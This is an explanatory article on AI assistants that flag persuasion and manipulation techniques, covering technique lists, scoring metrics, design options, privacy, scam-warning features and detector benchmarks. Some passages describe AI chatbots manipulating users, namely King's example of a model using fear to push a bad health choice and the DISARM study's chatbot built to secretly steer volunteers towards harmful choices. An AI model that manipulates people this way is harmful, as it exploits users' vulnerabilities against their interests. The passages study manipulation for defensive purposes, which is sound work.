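# AI Assistants That Warn Readers About Persuasion Techniques

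## What does it mean to flag a persuasion technique?

An AI assistant that warns about persuasion techniques is software that reads a message, article or chat alongside its user and points out attempts to influence them. It might mark a frightening line in a charity appeal, or a deadline that a seller made up. Researchers define a persuasion technique as a recognisable way of influencing a reader, whether or not the message is true. A flag is a mark on a particular passage that names the technique used there. "Warning" is a broader term for any notice about possible influence, including a general statement shown before reading.

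*A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) presents a working tool that highlights sentences on a web page and shows which technique it detected when the user hovers over one. Decades earlier, the Institute for Propaganda Analysis (1938), an American non-profit that began work in 1937, had its readers cut out advertisements and political speeches, paste them into a workbook and note the persuasion techniques in the margin.

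### An e-mail and its flags

Here is an invented fundraising e-mail, with the sentences numbered. Dana, who receives it, is a school nurse.

> **Subject: Hours left for Larkfield's night emergency department**
>
> Dear Dana,
>
> (1) The county council plans to close the night emergency department at Larkfield Hospital. (2) If it does, someone on your street will die waiting for an ambulance. (3) You have until midnight tonight to help us stop it. (4) Nine in ten members have acted. (5) As a school nurse, you know what ten lost minutes can do to a child.
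>
> (6) Our solicitor is preparing an objection. (7) A gift of £40 pays for fifteen minutes of her time. (8) You can also write to the council yourself. (9) Its address is at the foot of this page. (10) Please reply if you have questions.
>
> Larkfield Hospital Friends

An assistant might attach these notes:

| Passage | Note |
|---|---|
| Sentence 2 | Appeal to fear. It predicts a death near your home and offers no evidence. |
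| Sentence 3 | False urgency. The council votes in six weeks; midnight is the charity's own deadline. |
| Sentence 4 | Bandwagon. It offers other people's behaviour as a reason to give. "Acted" may mean signing a petition. |
| Sentence 5 | Targeting. It mentions your job, so the charity may have worded it from data about you. |
| Whole message | Omission. Under the council's plan, the night service moves to a larger hospital four miles away. |

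The assistant can write the notes on fear and bandwagon appeals from the e-mail alone, but the notes on urgency and omission require facts about the council that the e-mail doesn't include.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Larkfield Hospital Friends is trying to persuade Dana to give it money, which is not in itself a fault. Manipulation is a narrower kind of influence that works by hiding its aim or exploiting a weakness in judgement, instead of giving reasons the person can weigh. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, a post for the AI company Google DeepMind, draws a similar line for chatbots. King describes rational persuasion as using facts and evidence to help people make choices in their own interest, and harmful manipulation as exploiting emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to trick people into harmful choices. In King's example, one AI model gives a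 person facts for a sound healthcare decision, while another uses fear to press them into a bad one.

These definitions test both the means (whether a message uses facts or exploits a weakness) and the outcome (whether it is good or bad for the person). The two tests agree in King's example, but they can conflict. A leaflet that terrifies a smoker into quitting works on emotion but leaves the smoker better off, so it fits neither definition. The outcome test is also hard for an assistant to apply, because the assistant sees the message but not what happens to the reader afterwards. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis judged by means alone, writing of the intelligent citizen, "He does not want to be duped, even in a 'good' cause."

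People also disagree about whether particular techniques are manipulative. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) sorts persuasion strategies into aligned, coercive and distortive ones. It counts social proof, an appeal to what most people do or believe, as aligned if the appeal is accurate and beneficial, so "nine in ten members have acted" can be fine if it is true. Other lists class social proof as a propaganda technique even when the numbers are accurate. An assistant can therefore be right to flag a message as "bandwagon" while people still dispute whether the message is manipulative, and an assistant that only names techniques makes a much weaker claim than one that calls them manipulative.

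### The lists of techniques

An assistant needs a list of techniques to look for. The best-known early list is the Institute's seven "propaganda devices" of November 1937: name calling, glittering generalities, transfer, testimonial, plain folks, card stacking and band wagon. *Authorship and Origins of the Seven Propaganda Devices* (Sproule, 2001) traces them to Clyde Miller, a journalist who taught at Columbia University's Teachers College, and reports an estimate that a million schoolchildren were using the Institute's approach within a few years. Name calling means giving a person or idea a bad label so that the audience condemns it without examining the evidence. Card stacking means arranging the case by omission, false emphasis or lies. The Institute considered card stacking the hardest device to detect, partly because readers lack the information to expose it.

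Lee and Lee (1995), in *The Iconography of Propaganda Analysis*, a reprint of text from 1939, give each of the seven devices a pictogram that serves as a kind of flag, such as a thumb turned down for name calling and an ace of spades for card stacking. The reprint's editor inserted the pictograms at the matching points of a political text.

Software researchers needed something finer. Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, had professional annotators mark 18 techniques in 451 news articles, most of them from outlets with a reputation for propaganda. Three of the definitions, shortened:

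- *Loaded language*: words with strong emotional implications, positive or negative, that serve to influence an audience.
- *Appeal to fear or prejudice*: building support for an idea by instilling anxiety or panic about the alternative.
- *Bandwagon*: urging people to join in because everyone else is doing so.

The annotators marked 7,485 passages. Loaded language accounts for 2,547 of them, bandwagon for 17 and straw man (refuting a distorted version of an opponent's position) for 15. The team chose only techniques that a person can judge from the article itself. It dropped card stacking because spotting it means comparing the article with outside sources. So the list covers the techniques in sentences 2 and 4 of the Larkfield e-mail, but not the omitted fact about the other hospital. It also has no entry for a false deadline or for a mention of the reader's job.

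The later list has 23 techniques in six groups, and *News Categorization, Framing and Persuasion Techniques* (Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2023) gives the European Commission's instructions for applying it to news. Attack on reputation targets people instead of the topic. Justification supports a statement with an explanation or appeal, simplification oversimplifies a problem's causes or choices, and distraction leads away from the subject. A call urges the reader to act or think a certain way, and manipulative wording uses loaded, vague or exaggerated language. The reputation group includes guilt by association, which *PCoT* (2025) defines as attacking an opponent by linking them to something with strongly negative connotations for the audience.

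In *Multilingual Multifaceted Understanding of Online News*, Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues applied the 23 techniques to 1,612 articles in six European languages and collected more than 37,000 marked passages. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026) keeps the six groups but has 25 techniques.

Researchers picked all of these techniques by hand from earlier scholarship. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, instead used a language model to name the tactics in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages. Two researchers then merged the resulting 28,000 labels into 48 strategies, which again include hiding information.

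### A technique is not a falsehood

The flag on sentence 2 means that the sentence works by frightening Dana. Its claim that closing the department would lead to deaths may well be true, and she would check it using ambulance times and the distance to the other hospital. Sentence 1 has no flag but could still be false, because this kind of assistant finds nothing to mark in a lie that is stated calmly.

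Honest people use the listed techniques all the time, as Lee and Lee conceded about the original seven. A doctor who tells a patient that untreated high blood pressure can cause a stroke is building support for treatment by raising anxiety about the alternative, which is nearly word for word the 2019 definition of an appeal to fear. The 2019 list's examples are often just as ordinary, such as "Is he ready to be the Mayor?" for doubt and "better late than never" for the thought-terminating cliché. A technique's frequency in misinformation also doesn't make it a sign of falsehood. Guo and colleagues found emotional appeals in about 65% of their fact-checked claims, but accurate claims on the same subjects might use them just as often.

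A serious objection is that flagging can favour whichever side sounds calm. Suppose the council answers the charity with a notice: "Overnight services will be consolidated at a regional site." The assistant flags nothing in the notice, but gives the patients' group four flags and a note about omission. If flags lower a reader's opinion of a message, the assistant has helped the council and penalised people for expressing a reasonable fear. The Institute faced a similar complaint as the Second World War approached, because it analysed the self-serving language of the democracies as well as that of Nazi Germany. Sproule recounts how the columnist Max Lerner accused it of breeding a "universal skepticism" that helped Hitler.

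The Institute had an answer that defenders of flags can still give. It wrote that pointing out appeals to emotion was "not to condemn emotion", and it repeatedly told readers to judge the worth of a message separately. Lee and Lee advised separating the device from the idea, then seeing what the idea amounts to on its own merits. On this account, a flag prompts the reader to look harder at one sentence. Dana looks, finds that the drive to the other hospital takes ten minutes longer, and may still give her £40.

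The answer is logically sound, but it depends on readers taking flags that way, and a result from Guo and colleagues gives some reason to worry. They had Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash simulate US adults and rate how believable short claims about recent events were, on a scale from 1 to 7. With no briefing, the model rated true claims 0.88 points above false ones. A briefing on persuasion strategies cut that difference to 0.44, because ratings of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82 while ratings of false claims did not fall. When the researchers added a short reminder that a persuasion strategy doesn't by itself make a claim false, the difference rose to 1.96.

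OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini improved with or without the reminder. In the team's experiment with 749 US adults, belief in true claims hardly changed under any briefing. These results concern a lesson given before reading, not flags on passages, but the reminder is one line of text, and an assistant could print it beside every flag.

### Discernment and general doubt

The Gemini result measured discernment, which is how well someone tells misleading content from sound content, not how much they doubt. Suppose Mira and Tom each read ten claims, five true and five false. Mira rejects four of the false claims and one of the true ones. Tom also rejects four of the false claims, but he rejects four of the true ones too, so his discernment is worse even though he doubts more.

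Mira rejects 80% of false claims and 20% of true ones, while Tom rejects 80% of both. A study that counted only rejected falsehoods would score them equally, even though Tom's verdicts contain no information about which claims are true. The difference between the share of false claims a person rejects and the share of true ones they reject is 60 percentage points for Mira and zero for Tom. An assistant that made its users as indiscriminate as Tom would look successful in any test that left out true claims. Guo and colleagues point out that people already doubt true news more than they believe false news, so making them doubt everything more could make them less accurate.

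When people give ratings instead of verdicts, the usual measure, as in the Gemini experiment, is the average rating of true claims minus the average rating of false ones. This difference can also grow because raters start using the ends of the scale more, so Guo and colleagues computed the chance that a rater places a true claim above a false one as well. For GPT-4o-mini, adding the reminder to the strategy briefing widened the difference from 1.61 to 2.06 points, while that chance stayed between 81% and 82%.

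### Scoring the flags

The flags also need a score. Suppose a careful human reader marks sentences 2, 3, 4 and 5 of the Larkfield e-mail, and a cheap assistant flags 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7. The flags on 6 and 7 are false alarms, because the assistant mistook the solicitor in sentence 6 for an appeal to authority and "gift" in sentence 7 for loaded language.

*Precision* is the share of flags that are right, here three out of five, or 0.60. *Recall* is the share of real cases that get a flag, here three out of four, or 0.75. Dana can use precision to judge how much attention a flag deserves, and recall to judge how much an unflagged sentence should reassure her. *F1* is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67. The omitted hospital doesn't affect these scores because there is no sentence to flag for it.

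F1 is easy to misread. An assistant that flagged all ten sentences would have a precision of 0.40, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.57, not far below the cheap assistant's 0.67. Da San Martino and colleagues ran the same check on their news articles. Marking every sentence as propaganda gave a precision of 0.24 and an F1 of 0.39, so a detector's score on that test means little until it is well clear of 0.39. (When flags cover parts of sentences, the team gives partial credit. If a system marks forty characters and the annotators put the same label on thirty of them, the flag counts as 0.75 towards precision.)

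*Cohen's kappa* handles the problem of luck directly, by comparing two judges and subtracting the agreement that chance alone would give:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The cheap assistant and the human reader agree on seven of the ten sentences: both flag three and both leave four unflagged, so $p_o$ is 0.7. The assistant flags 50% of the sentences and the human flags 40%. Two judges flagging at random at those rates would both flag a sentence 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the time and both leave it unflagged 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the time, so $p_e$ is 0.5. Kappa is therefore (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. It is 0 for the assistant that flags everything.

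Kappa also measures how well people agree with one another, and their agreement depends on what they are asked to judge. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) report a kappa of 0.86 among three experts who judged whether whole news articles were propaganda. When experts marked individual techniques in articles written by a language model, agreement was substantial for loaded language but only moderate for doubt and exaggeration.

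Da San Martino and colleagues used a related measure of agreement that also accounts for where each mark begins and ends. Their two pairs of annotators scored only 0.24 and 0.28 before discussing their marks. Most disagreements arose because one annotator had missed something, and 53% of the marks made by only one person were kept after discussion.

An apparent false alarm may be a technique that the human annotators overlooked. Jose and Greenstadt (2024) raised this possibility in *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* after finding that the language models of the time had very low precision on the same news articles.

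## How does an assistant get from a message to a warning?

An assistant would produce the notes beside the Larkfield e-mail through several separate operations, each of which can fail in its own way. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes five of them for a proposed tool called "rhetoric highlighting". Forethought is a research non-profit that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its tool would run wherever people read or write and mark emotionally loaded language, insinuation, selective quoting, misrepresented citations, buried assumptions and misleading statistics. It is meant to flag sentences that are persuasive but misleading, so it needs background facts as well as a list of techniques.

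### From the e-mail to the flags

On Dana's e-mail, the five steps would go roughly like this:

1. The assistant splits the text into explicit and implied claims. Sentence 4 states that nine in ten members have acted, and implies that they gave money. Sentence 3 states a deadline of midnight, and implies that a gift tomorrow would come too late.
2. It fetches passages from any works that the text cites, along with other background. The charity cites nothing, so the assistant has to search the council's website, where it finds a vote in six weeks' time and a plan to move the night service four miles away.
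3. It runs classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories and usually attach a confidence score. There is one for each kind of problem. The fear classifier gives sentence 2 a high score, and the urgency classifier gives sentence 3 a high score because midnight doesn't match the date of the vote.
4. It estimates how much each problem matters. The false deadline could push Dana into paying before she has looked anything up. "Nine in ten members have acted" probably adds only a little pressure.
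5. It chooses the flags to show, weighing their severity, how clear they would be to the reader, and whether they repeat one another. If the charity had written three frightening sentences, one flag could cover them all.

Dana might end up with two notes out of a possible five, on the deadline and the omitted hospital.

If each of the five steps went right nine times in ten, and the errors were independent, the assistant would correctly flag a real problem in the e-mail only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Users can't see some of these errors. If the search in step 2 misses the council's plan, Dana gets no note about the other hospital and can't tell that one is missing. Step 1 could instead lead to an unfair note, such as one attacking the claim that a late gift would be useless, which the charity never wrote.

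The last two steps also require judgements beyond a classifier's score. An assistant built for donors would put the false deadline first, but a reader who lives next door to Larkfield may care far more about the four miles. Forethought's design leaves some of these judgements to the reader, who could hide whole categories of flags or click through to the evidence behind one.

Forethought also proposes a "write mode", in which the same software helps writers tighten their reasoning and avoid misrepresenting things by accident. It compares this to linting, the automatic checks that programmers run on their code. A volunteer at Larkfield Hospital Friends who typed sentence 2 might get a suggestion to give the distance to the other hospital. Forethought's suggested first products include an editor plugin that points out claims likely to be misread, and a button that checks whether a cited paper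 supports the sentence citing it.

Write mode is useful because the author knows why the deadline is midnight, which the assistant can only guess, and because one check serves everyone who later reads the message. But it depends on the author's good faith, since someone who wants to mislead could use the same tool to reword a message until the flags disappear.

### What an hour of reading costs

Forethought worked out the cost of running all this for one reader. It assumed that a person takes two minutes over a page of 20 sentences, and so reads 30 pages an hour. For each sentence the assistant makes five calls to a language model, at 1,000 tokens a call. (A token is a word or a piece of one, and AI companies bill by the token.) That gives:

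$$30 \times 20 \times 5 \times 1{,}000 = 3{,}000{,}000 \text{ tokens an hour}$$

Forethought estimated that an hour of reading would cost $1 or more at December 2025 prices, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars with a more expensive model. An hour costs three times the price of a million tokens, so the estimate can be updated as prices change. Forethought's $1 corresponds to about 33 cents per million tokens, and $100 corresponds to about $33. At $2 per million, the hour would cost $6. Companies generally charge more for tokens that a model writes than for tokens it reads. If each call read 800 tokens and wrote 200, the hour would cost 2.4 times the price per million tokens read plus 0.6 times the price per million tokens written.

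Checking the ten sentences of the Larkfield e-mail takes 50,000 tokens, a sixtieth of the hourly total. At $2 per million tokens, that would cost 10 cents, which is little for one suspicious message but expensive if the assistant checks every message in an inbox.

Forethought thinks its allowance of 1,000 tokens for each of five calls is probably excessive. A cheap classifier could also save tokens by screening every sentence and passing only the doubtful ones to a better model. If it passed on one in ten, the better model would use only 300,000 tokens an hour, but any technique the classifier missed would never reach it. Analysing a page of 20 sentences takes 100,000 tokens, so at $2 per million a news site could annotate it once for 20 cents and show the result to everyone. Sharing the result this way doesn't help with a private message that has one reader.

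Speed is another limit. Two minutes for 20 sentences leaves six seconds for each, and the calls can't all run at once, because the assistant has to find a problem before it can judge how serious it is. Unless it works ahead of the reader, it will flag sentences after the reader has moved past them.

### Tools people can already use

*A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* describes a working tool that covers part of Forethought's plan. The tool, Verification Assistant, is one component of a Chrome extension with more than 140,000 users, built by the University of Sheffield and the news agency AFP. A user submits the address of an article or post. A server extracts the text and sends it to several services in parallel, including a classifier for 23 persuasion techniques. The classifier, which still makes many mistakes, gives each sentence a confidence score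 for each technique. The user can select a technique from a list to see only the sentences flagged for it, or move a slider to set the minimum score for highlighting a sentence.

A slider like this would help with the cheap assistant that wrongly flagged the Larkfield solicitor and the word "gift". Suppose its scores were 0.92 for sentence 2, 0.85 for sentence 3, 0.60 for sentence 4, 0.40 for sentence 6, 0.35 for sentence 7 and 0.20 for sentence 5. With the slider at 0.3, Dana sees five flags, two of them false alarms. At 0.5 she sees three, all correct. At 0.7 she also loses the bandwagon flag, which was correct. No setting would flag the mention of her job in sentence 5 without also showing both false alarms.

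The slider lets the user choose which flags to see, a choice Forethought's tool would make itself in its last step, but the two use different criteria. The slider filters by confidence, which is how sure the classifier is that a technique is present. Confidence doesn't measure whether the technique matters, so moving the slider up can remove the flag on a damaging half-truth while keeping one on harmless loaded wording.

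For background, the tool compares the text with databases of claims that fact-checkers have already debunked, and warns about sites on lists of unreliable sources. This helps with a recycled hoax but not with a local story like Larkfield's. The developers surveyed 72 people at a fact-checkers' conference, who rated their satisfaction with the tool at 3.56 out of 5 on average. In separate sessions, professional users asked for explanations, and the team added pop-ups that describe what each classifier measures. These users check public articles and posts for a living, so their views may not apply to people reading their own e-mail.

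The warnings with the widest reach run on phones and target scams. During calls that might be scams, Google's Android software checks for speech patterns common among fraudsters. According to Google's help page *Use Scam Detection*, the phone alerts the user with a notification, a sound and a vibration when the likelihood of a scam is high. The user can then tap "End call" or "Not a scam". Google cautions there that the feature is "not 100% accurate". Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*, a 2026 post, lists the feature as available on Pixel phones in twelve countries and on Samsung's Galaxy S26 series in the United States.

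The same post reports that scam warnings in the Google Messages app have reached more than 20 countries. On some of the newest phones in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, a language model on the device also analyses texts for slower schemes, such as a fake romance that leads up to a fraudulent investment. In October, Simons (2026) reported in *Your Android phone is getting these 4 new anti-scam features* that Google was bringing scam warnings for chat notifications to many more Android phones.

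WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app, followed on December 8, when its optional Scam Alert reached all users after a test period, Starks (2026) reports in *Meta debuts WhatsApp scam alerts, powered by machine learning*. When the model finds a likely scam, the app pauses the chat before the user can start typing and shows details such as where the sender is messaging from and which groups the two people share. Meta (2026) explains in an engineering post that the model checks only messages from people outside the user's contacts and learned from scam conversations that users had reported.

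These phone features check whether a conversation as a whole is probably a scam. They don't name the technique in each sentence, and they presumably wouldn't flag the Larkfield e-mail, since the charity and the solicitor are both real. This narrow task is easier to automate, and it makes a forceful warning easier to justify.

Neither company has published much evidence on how often the warnings are right. Google reports over 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month in its post, but that total includes everything its systems blocked before anyone saw it. It also describes an IT professional who hung up on a convincing fake bank call after a warning appeared, but an anecdote chosen by the company is weak evidence about the typical user.

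Meta plans to judge accuracy partly by counting how many people trust the sender after a warning and how many block and report them. If a victim believes the scammer and marks the chat as trusted, a correct warning will count as a false alarm. Scam Alert also never flags a trusted chat again, so a scammer can avoid later alerts by persuading the target to mark the chat as trusted.

### Underline, label, explanation or interruption

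A designer can present the same finding more or less forcefully. For sentence 3, the mildest form would be an underline beneath "until midnight tonight". A label would add "False urgency", and a one-line explanation would say that the council votes in six weeks. An interruption would cover the e-mail with a notice that Dana had to close before she could reach the donation link. Forethought favours the gentler forms, with subtle underlining for minor issues, a different colour for each type of manipulation, and an explanation when the reader hovers over the text.

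Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, asked people which of these forms they would use. DISARM is an interface that marks manipulation by an AI chatbot during a conversation, so the results concern live chats, not articles or e-mails. The team interviewed 12 volunteers for about 45 minutes each. Each volunteer picked a topic and exchanged at least seven messages with a chatbot that was secretly steering them towards a harmful choice. The researchers then reviewed the conversation with them and asked about the flags they had opened and those they had ignored.

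The prototype offered a lot of information:

- After the chatbot's third reply, a compulsory notice warned that it could be manipulative.
- Tags under individual replies named one of three kinds of pressure: emotional, cognitive or social.
- A "Scan" of a reply highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic, and gave an explanation and the hidden motive it might serve.
- A panel beside the chat kept running counts and a detailed list of every tactic so far.
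- A one-page summary appeared at the end.

The volunteers rarely used the side panel. They said it had an overwhelming amount of information, and often continued the conversation instead. They did read the tags, which took no effort, and opened scans when they wanted more. One volunteer, who had earlier felt pressured but couldn't explain why, said the tags "made it more apparent" that the chatbot was pushing. The volunteers wanted the highlighting on the original words instead of in a separate view. Some complained that the first notice covered the screen before they had finished reading the reply it was about.

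So the designers dropped the panel. The final version interrupts the user only once, with a compulsory notice that appears after a delay. The tags and scans remain, and the summary shrinks to a small button in the corner that grows and wiggles when the chatbot uses another tactic. Smith and colleagues then tested this version in an experiment with 488 people.

The interviews are good evidence that people don't read a crowded panel, since participants ignored it even with a researcher watching. They are weaker evidence about the general public, because the volunteers were aged 22 to 35, all had or were working towards a degree, and the researchers recruited them through their own networks.

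The flags were also unusually reliable. DISARM doesn't have to detect tactics from text, the hard part of Forethought's pipeline, because the researchers built the chatbot themselves and the interface reads the tactic from the chatbot's plan for each reply. The team had tried to detect tactics from the text alone and given up. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately (kappas of 0.35 to 0.49), while a language model's labels matched theirs barely better than chance (0.01 to 0.11). No volunteer rejected a tag outright, but an interface that relied on that language model would have shown them many wrong tags.

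A warning could also show the user what a scammer would probably write next. *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (Tan, See and Kok, 2025) proposes a chatbot that reads a conversation, scores how likely it is to be a scam, and predicts a scammer's next message, which only the user can see. If the stranger then sends something very similar, the user has a reason for suspicion that they can check for themselves, whereas in a genuine chat with a friend the prediction would look absurd.

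The team showed 78 people eight written conversations, four of them scams. Participants without help judged 89.6% of the conversations correctly, and those with the scores and predictions judged 95.2% correctly. The largest share of the gain came from a fake job offer, which only 64% of people recognised unaided, while at least 94% recognised each of the other three scams. On the four genuine conversations, accuracy rose from 91.0% to 93.5%. Tan and colleagues wrote the predictions and set the scores by hand, already knowing the right answers. A participant could therefore have done well just by following the score, so the experiment can't separate the value of the predictions from the value of a perfect detector.

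A more drastic option is to change the page. The University of Notre Dame's *AI browser plug-ins to help consumers improve digital privacy literacy* describes Dark Pita, a 2024 research plugin for websites such as Amazon and Netflix. It detected manipulative page designs, explained the likely harm, such as financial loss, and let the user remove them from the page. An assistant that did the same for Dana would hide sentence 3. Removing a misleading button makes sense, but an e-mail is somebody's speech, and Dana would no longer be reading what the charity wrote.

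An interruption is justified when the loss could be large and false alarms are rare. WhatsApp's pause applies where losses could be large, and limiting it to strangers helps keep false alarms rare. A pop-up for every bandwagon appeal would rarely prevent a large loss and would often be a false alarm, so users would soon learn to dismiss it without reading.

Designers also have to choose when the assistant runs. The verification plugin works on request, which keeps costs down and suits professionals who are already suspicious. But someone who finds the Larkfield e-mail convincing wouldn't think to ask. An assistant that is always on avoids this problem but has to read everything, including messages that have nothing to do with persuasion. DISARM's tags and scans are a workable compromise, because the short label appears automatically and the explanation appears only when the reader clicks.

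### Who else sees the message

Software that reads a person's messages runs either on their own device or on a company's computers. The choice matters little for the verification plugin, because the user sends the server the address of a public article, which reveals not much more than an interest in that article. The plugin's browser code is open source, but its server code is private, so outsiders can't inspect that part. A tool that handled Dana's e-mail the same way would send the company her name, her job and the cause she was thinking of supporting.

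Both phone companies keep most of the work on the device. According to Google's help page, call audio and transcripts stay off Google's servers and the phone doesn't store them. Call warnings are off until the user turns them on. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* attributes this default to calls being more fleeting than messages, which a phone already stores.

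Spam protection in Google Messages is on by default and shares more with Google. According to another Google help page, the app uploads any web link in a message to check whether it is malicious. Google may briefly process the contents of unencrypted messages on its servers and use the resulting signals to train its models. It temporarily stores the phone numbers of senders who aren't in the user's contacts. If Larkfield's appeal came as a text message, the app would send Google the link to the donation page.

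Simons says an optional Enhanced Protection mode adds analysis in the cloud. Li (2026), in *Google Messages rolling out Enhanced Protection mode against spam and scams*, reported its arrival on phones in late October. Larger models need more computing power than a phone has, so users may have to give up some privacy for better warnings.

Meta has done more to limit what it learns, because WhatsApp promises end-to-end encryption, meaning that only the people in a chat can read it. The model runs on the phone, and Meta receives only totals, such as how many warnings appeared across many users, with random noise added so that no individual's data can noticeably change the result. Message content leaves the phone only if the user reports the chat, or marks it as trusted and agrees to share the last five messages.

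Even when messages are processed on the device, a program that checks private messages for scams could, with a different model, check them for political opinions. To guard against this, Meta publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and records each version in a public log before any phone downloads it. Researchers can then test what the model responds to, and Meta can't secretly send one person a special version. But scammers can also download the model and rewrite a message until the model no longer flags it.

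Messages also involve a second person, who never agreed to the analysis. When Google's call warnings are on, the phone beeps at the start of the call and every few minutes to let the other person know. WhatsApp doesn't tell the sender that a warning has appeared. Telling a scammer about the warning would defeat its purpose, but most of the strangers whose messages the model checks are presumably not scammers.

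Even if every model runs on Dana's own laptop, an assistant that writes notes like hers has to look up the council vote to learn that it is six weeks away. A search for "Larkfield night emergency department closure" reveals to the search company what she has been reading about.

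## How well can software recognise emotional appeals and other techniques?

The verification plugin and Forethought's proposed tool both need a classifier that can correctly identify which persuasion technique a sentence uses. The DISARM team tried to get one working and gave up. Published scores for such classifiers range from about 0.1 to above 0.9 out of 1, largely because researchers have tested them on very different tasks.

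### Building and scoring a detector

Most detectors are built from news articles in which people have marked passages. For a competition in 2020, the organisers reduced the 2019 list of 18 techniques to 14 and supplied 536 English articles with 8,981 marked passages. They provided 371 of the articles for building detectors, 75 for tuning them and 90 for scoring them. According to *Unmasking Propaganda* (Creanga, Lihor and Dinu, 2026), six trained annotators marked the articles independently, then settled their differences with help from an expert reviewer.

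A research team can then train a model by adjusting its internal numbers until its marks resemble the annotators'. Or it can give a general-purpose language model the list of techniques and prompt it to identify them. Prompting needs no marked articles, but the model has to infer what the annotators would count as each technique.

Either way, the team calculates an F1 score for each technique and then combines the scores. Suppose a test set has 100 marked passages, and a detector does this well:

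| Technique | Marked passages | Found | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 80 | 64 | 16 | 0.80 |
| Appeal to fear | 16 | 8 | 8 | 0.50 |
| Bandwagon | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Macro F1 averages the scores for the three techniques, giving (0.80 + 0.50 + 0) ÷ 3, or 0.43. Micro F1 averages over passages by pooling the results for all techniques before calculating a single score. With 72 correct flags, 25 false alarms and 28 misses, the detector has a micro F1 of 0.73.

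Bandwagon makes up a third of the macro score but only 4% of the passages. If the detector found two of the four bandwagon passages but raised one more false alarm, macro F1 would jump to 0.60, while micro F1 would rise only to 0.74. Macro scores are usually lower than micro scores because detectors usually do worst on rare techniques, which they have few examples to learn from.

*Spotting Persuasion* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case in which two different large models got exactly the same scores on English news, a micro F1 of 0.34 and a macro F1 of 0.04. Most likely, both models gave every paragraph the same one or two common labels. An assistant built on either model would look mediocre by micro F1 and useless by macro F1, and the macro score would be the more accurate guide for anyone who expected it to recognise 23 techniques.

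### Scores since 2020

The winning system in a 2020 competition reached an F1 of 0.62, but only at naming the technique in passages that the organisers had already marked. An assistant also has to find the passages. Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar (2026), in *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation*, tested two systems from that competition on finding passages and naming their techniques, and the systems got macro scores of 0.09 and 0.17.

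In a second competition, in 2023, entrants labelled whole paragraphs of news in nine languages, using the list of 23 techniques. According to Meguellati and colleagues, two of the strongest systems had micro scores of 0.38 and 0.40 on the English articles, and macro scores of 0.13 and 0.16. The organisers' simple baseline scored 0.20 (micro) and 0.07 (macro). The scores were low partly because the English articles contained only 19 of the 23 techniques. Meguellati and colleagues trained a small model on French articles machine-translated into English, which contained all 23, and it scored 0.41 (micro) and 0.22 (macro).

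The classifier in the verification plugin belongs to this generation. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* reports scores of 0.24 (macro) and 0.42 (micro) for it, averaged over nine languages, three of which were not in its training data. The plugin's separate classifier for opinionated writing scores 0.78 in English, so deciding whether a sentence is subjective is evidently much easier than choosing among 23 techniques.

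Jose and Greenstadt tested three general language models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, on six common techniques in news articles, using several kinds of prompt. GPT-4 did best, with a macro F1 of 0.16. They compared this with 0.67 for the winning system of 2020, but the comparison is probably unfair, because 0.67 is close to what that system scored when it was given the passages. The detector released by the makers of the 2019 corpus, which had to find passages itself, scored 0.14 on the same six techniques.

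These were models from early 2024. In October 2026 Creanga and colleagues published a test of 17 language models on the 2020 articles, with the easier task of identifying which of the 14 techniques appear anywhere in an article. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, with an F1 of 0.64. It found 78% of the techniques present, and 54% of the techniques it listed were correct.

The error rates that Creanga and colleagues report imply that the average article used about a third of the 14 techniques. A program that listed all 14 for every article would therefore score about 0.51, which beats eight of the 17 models. The team calls Gemini's 0.64 a macro score, but it is pooled across techniques. The average of Gemini's 14 separate scores is 0.52.

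Asking a model to explain its answers didn't reliably help it recognise techniques. When the prompt required an explanation for each technique, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 found 95% of the techniques present, but 63% of the techniques it listed were wrong. An assistant that explains its flags could easily have the same problem, since a model can write a plausible justification for a technique that isn't there.

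*ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a single sentence contained any propaganda technique, using sentences mostly from news. On English sentences, the most capable models in these tests, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.66 and 0.67, while a coin toss would score 0.47. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model small enough to run on a good laptop, scored 0.68, also without training on the labelled sentences. After that training, it scored about 0.74.

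The stronger models OpenAI and Google have released since may do better. But if GPT-5 can't beat a small model at this task, a lack of general ability may not be what keeps scores low. The small model improved when it was given thousands of examples of what these annotators counted as propaganda.

When software has to both find persuasive passages and name their techniques, current published F1 scores for English news are around 0.25. Kmainasi and colleagues' trained models had micro F1 scores of 0.24 to 0.26 in English and just over 0.4 in Arabic. Afroz and colleagues' trained model had a macro F1 of 0.24 on the 2020 articles and 0.41 on Indian news.

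Jose and colleagues' detector scored 0.30 when it had to mark the exact phrase, but 0.82 when it only had to identify whether a sentence contained a given technique. They used a separate small model for each of six common techniques. Flagging the right sentence is good enough for most readers, so this approach is sensible, but it leaves out the rare techniques.

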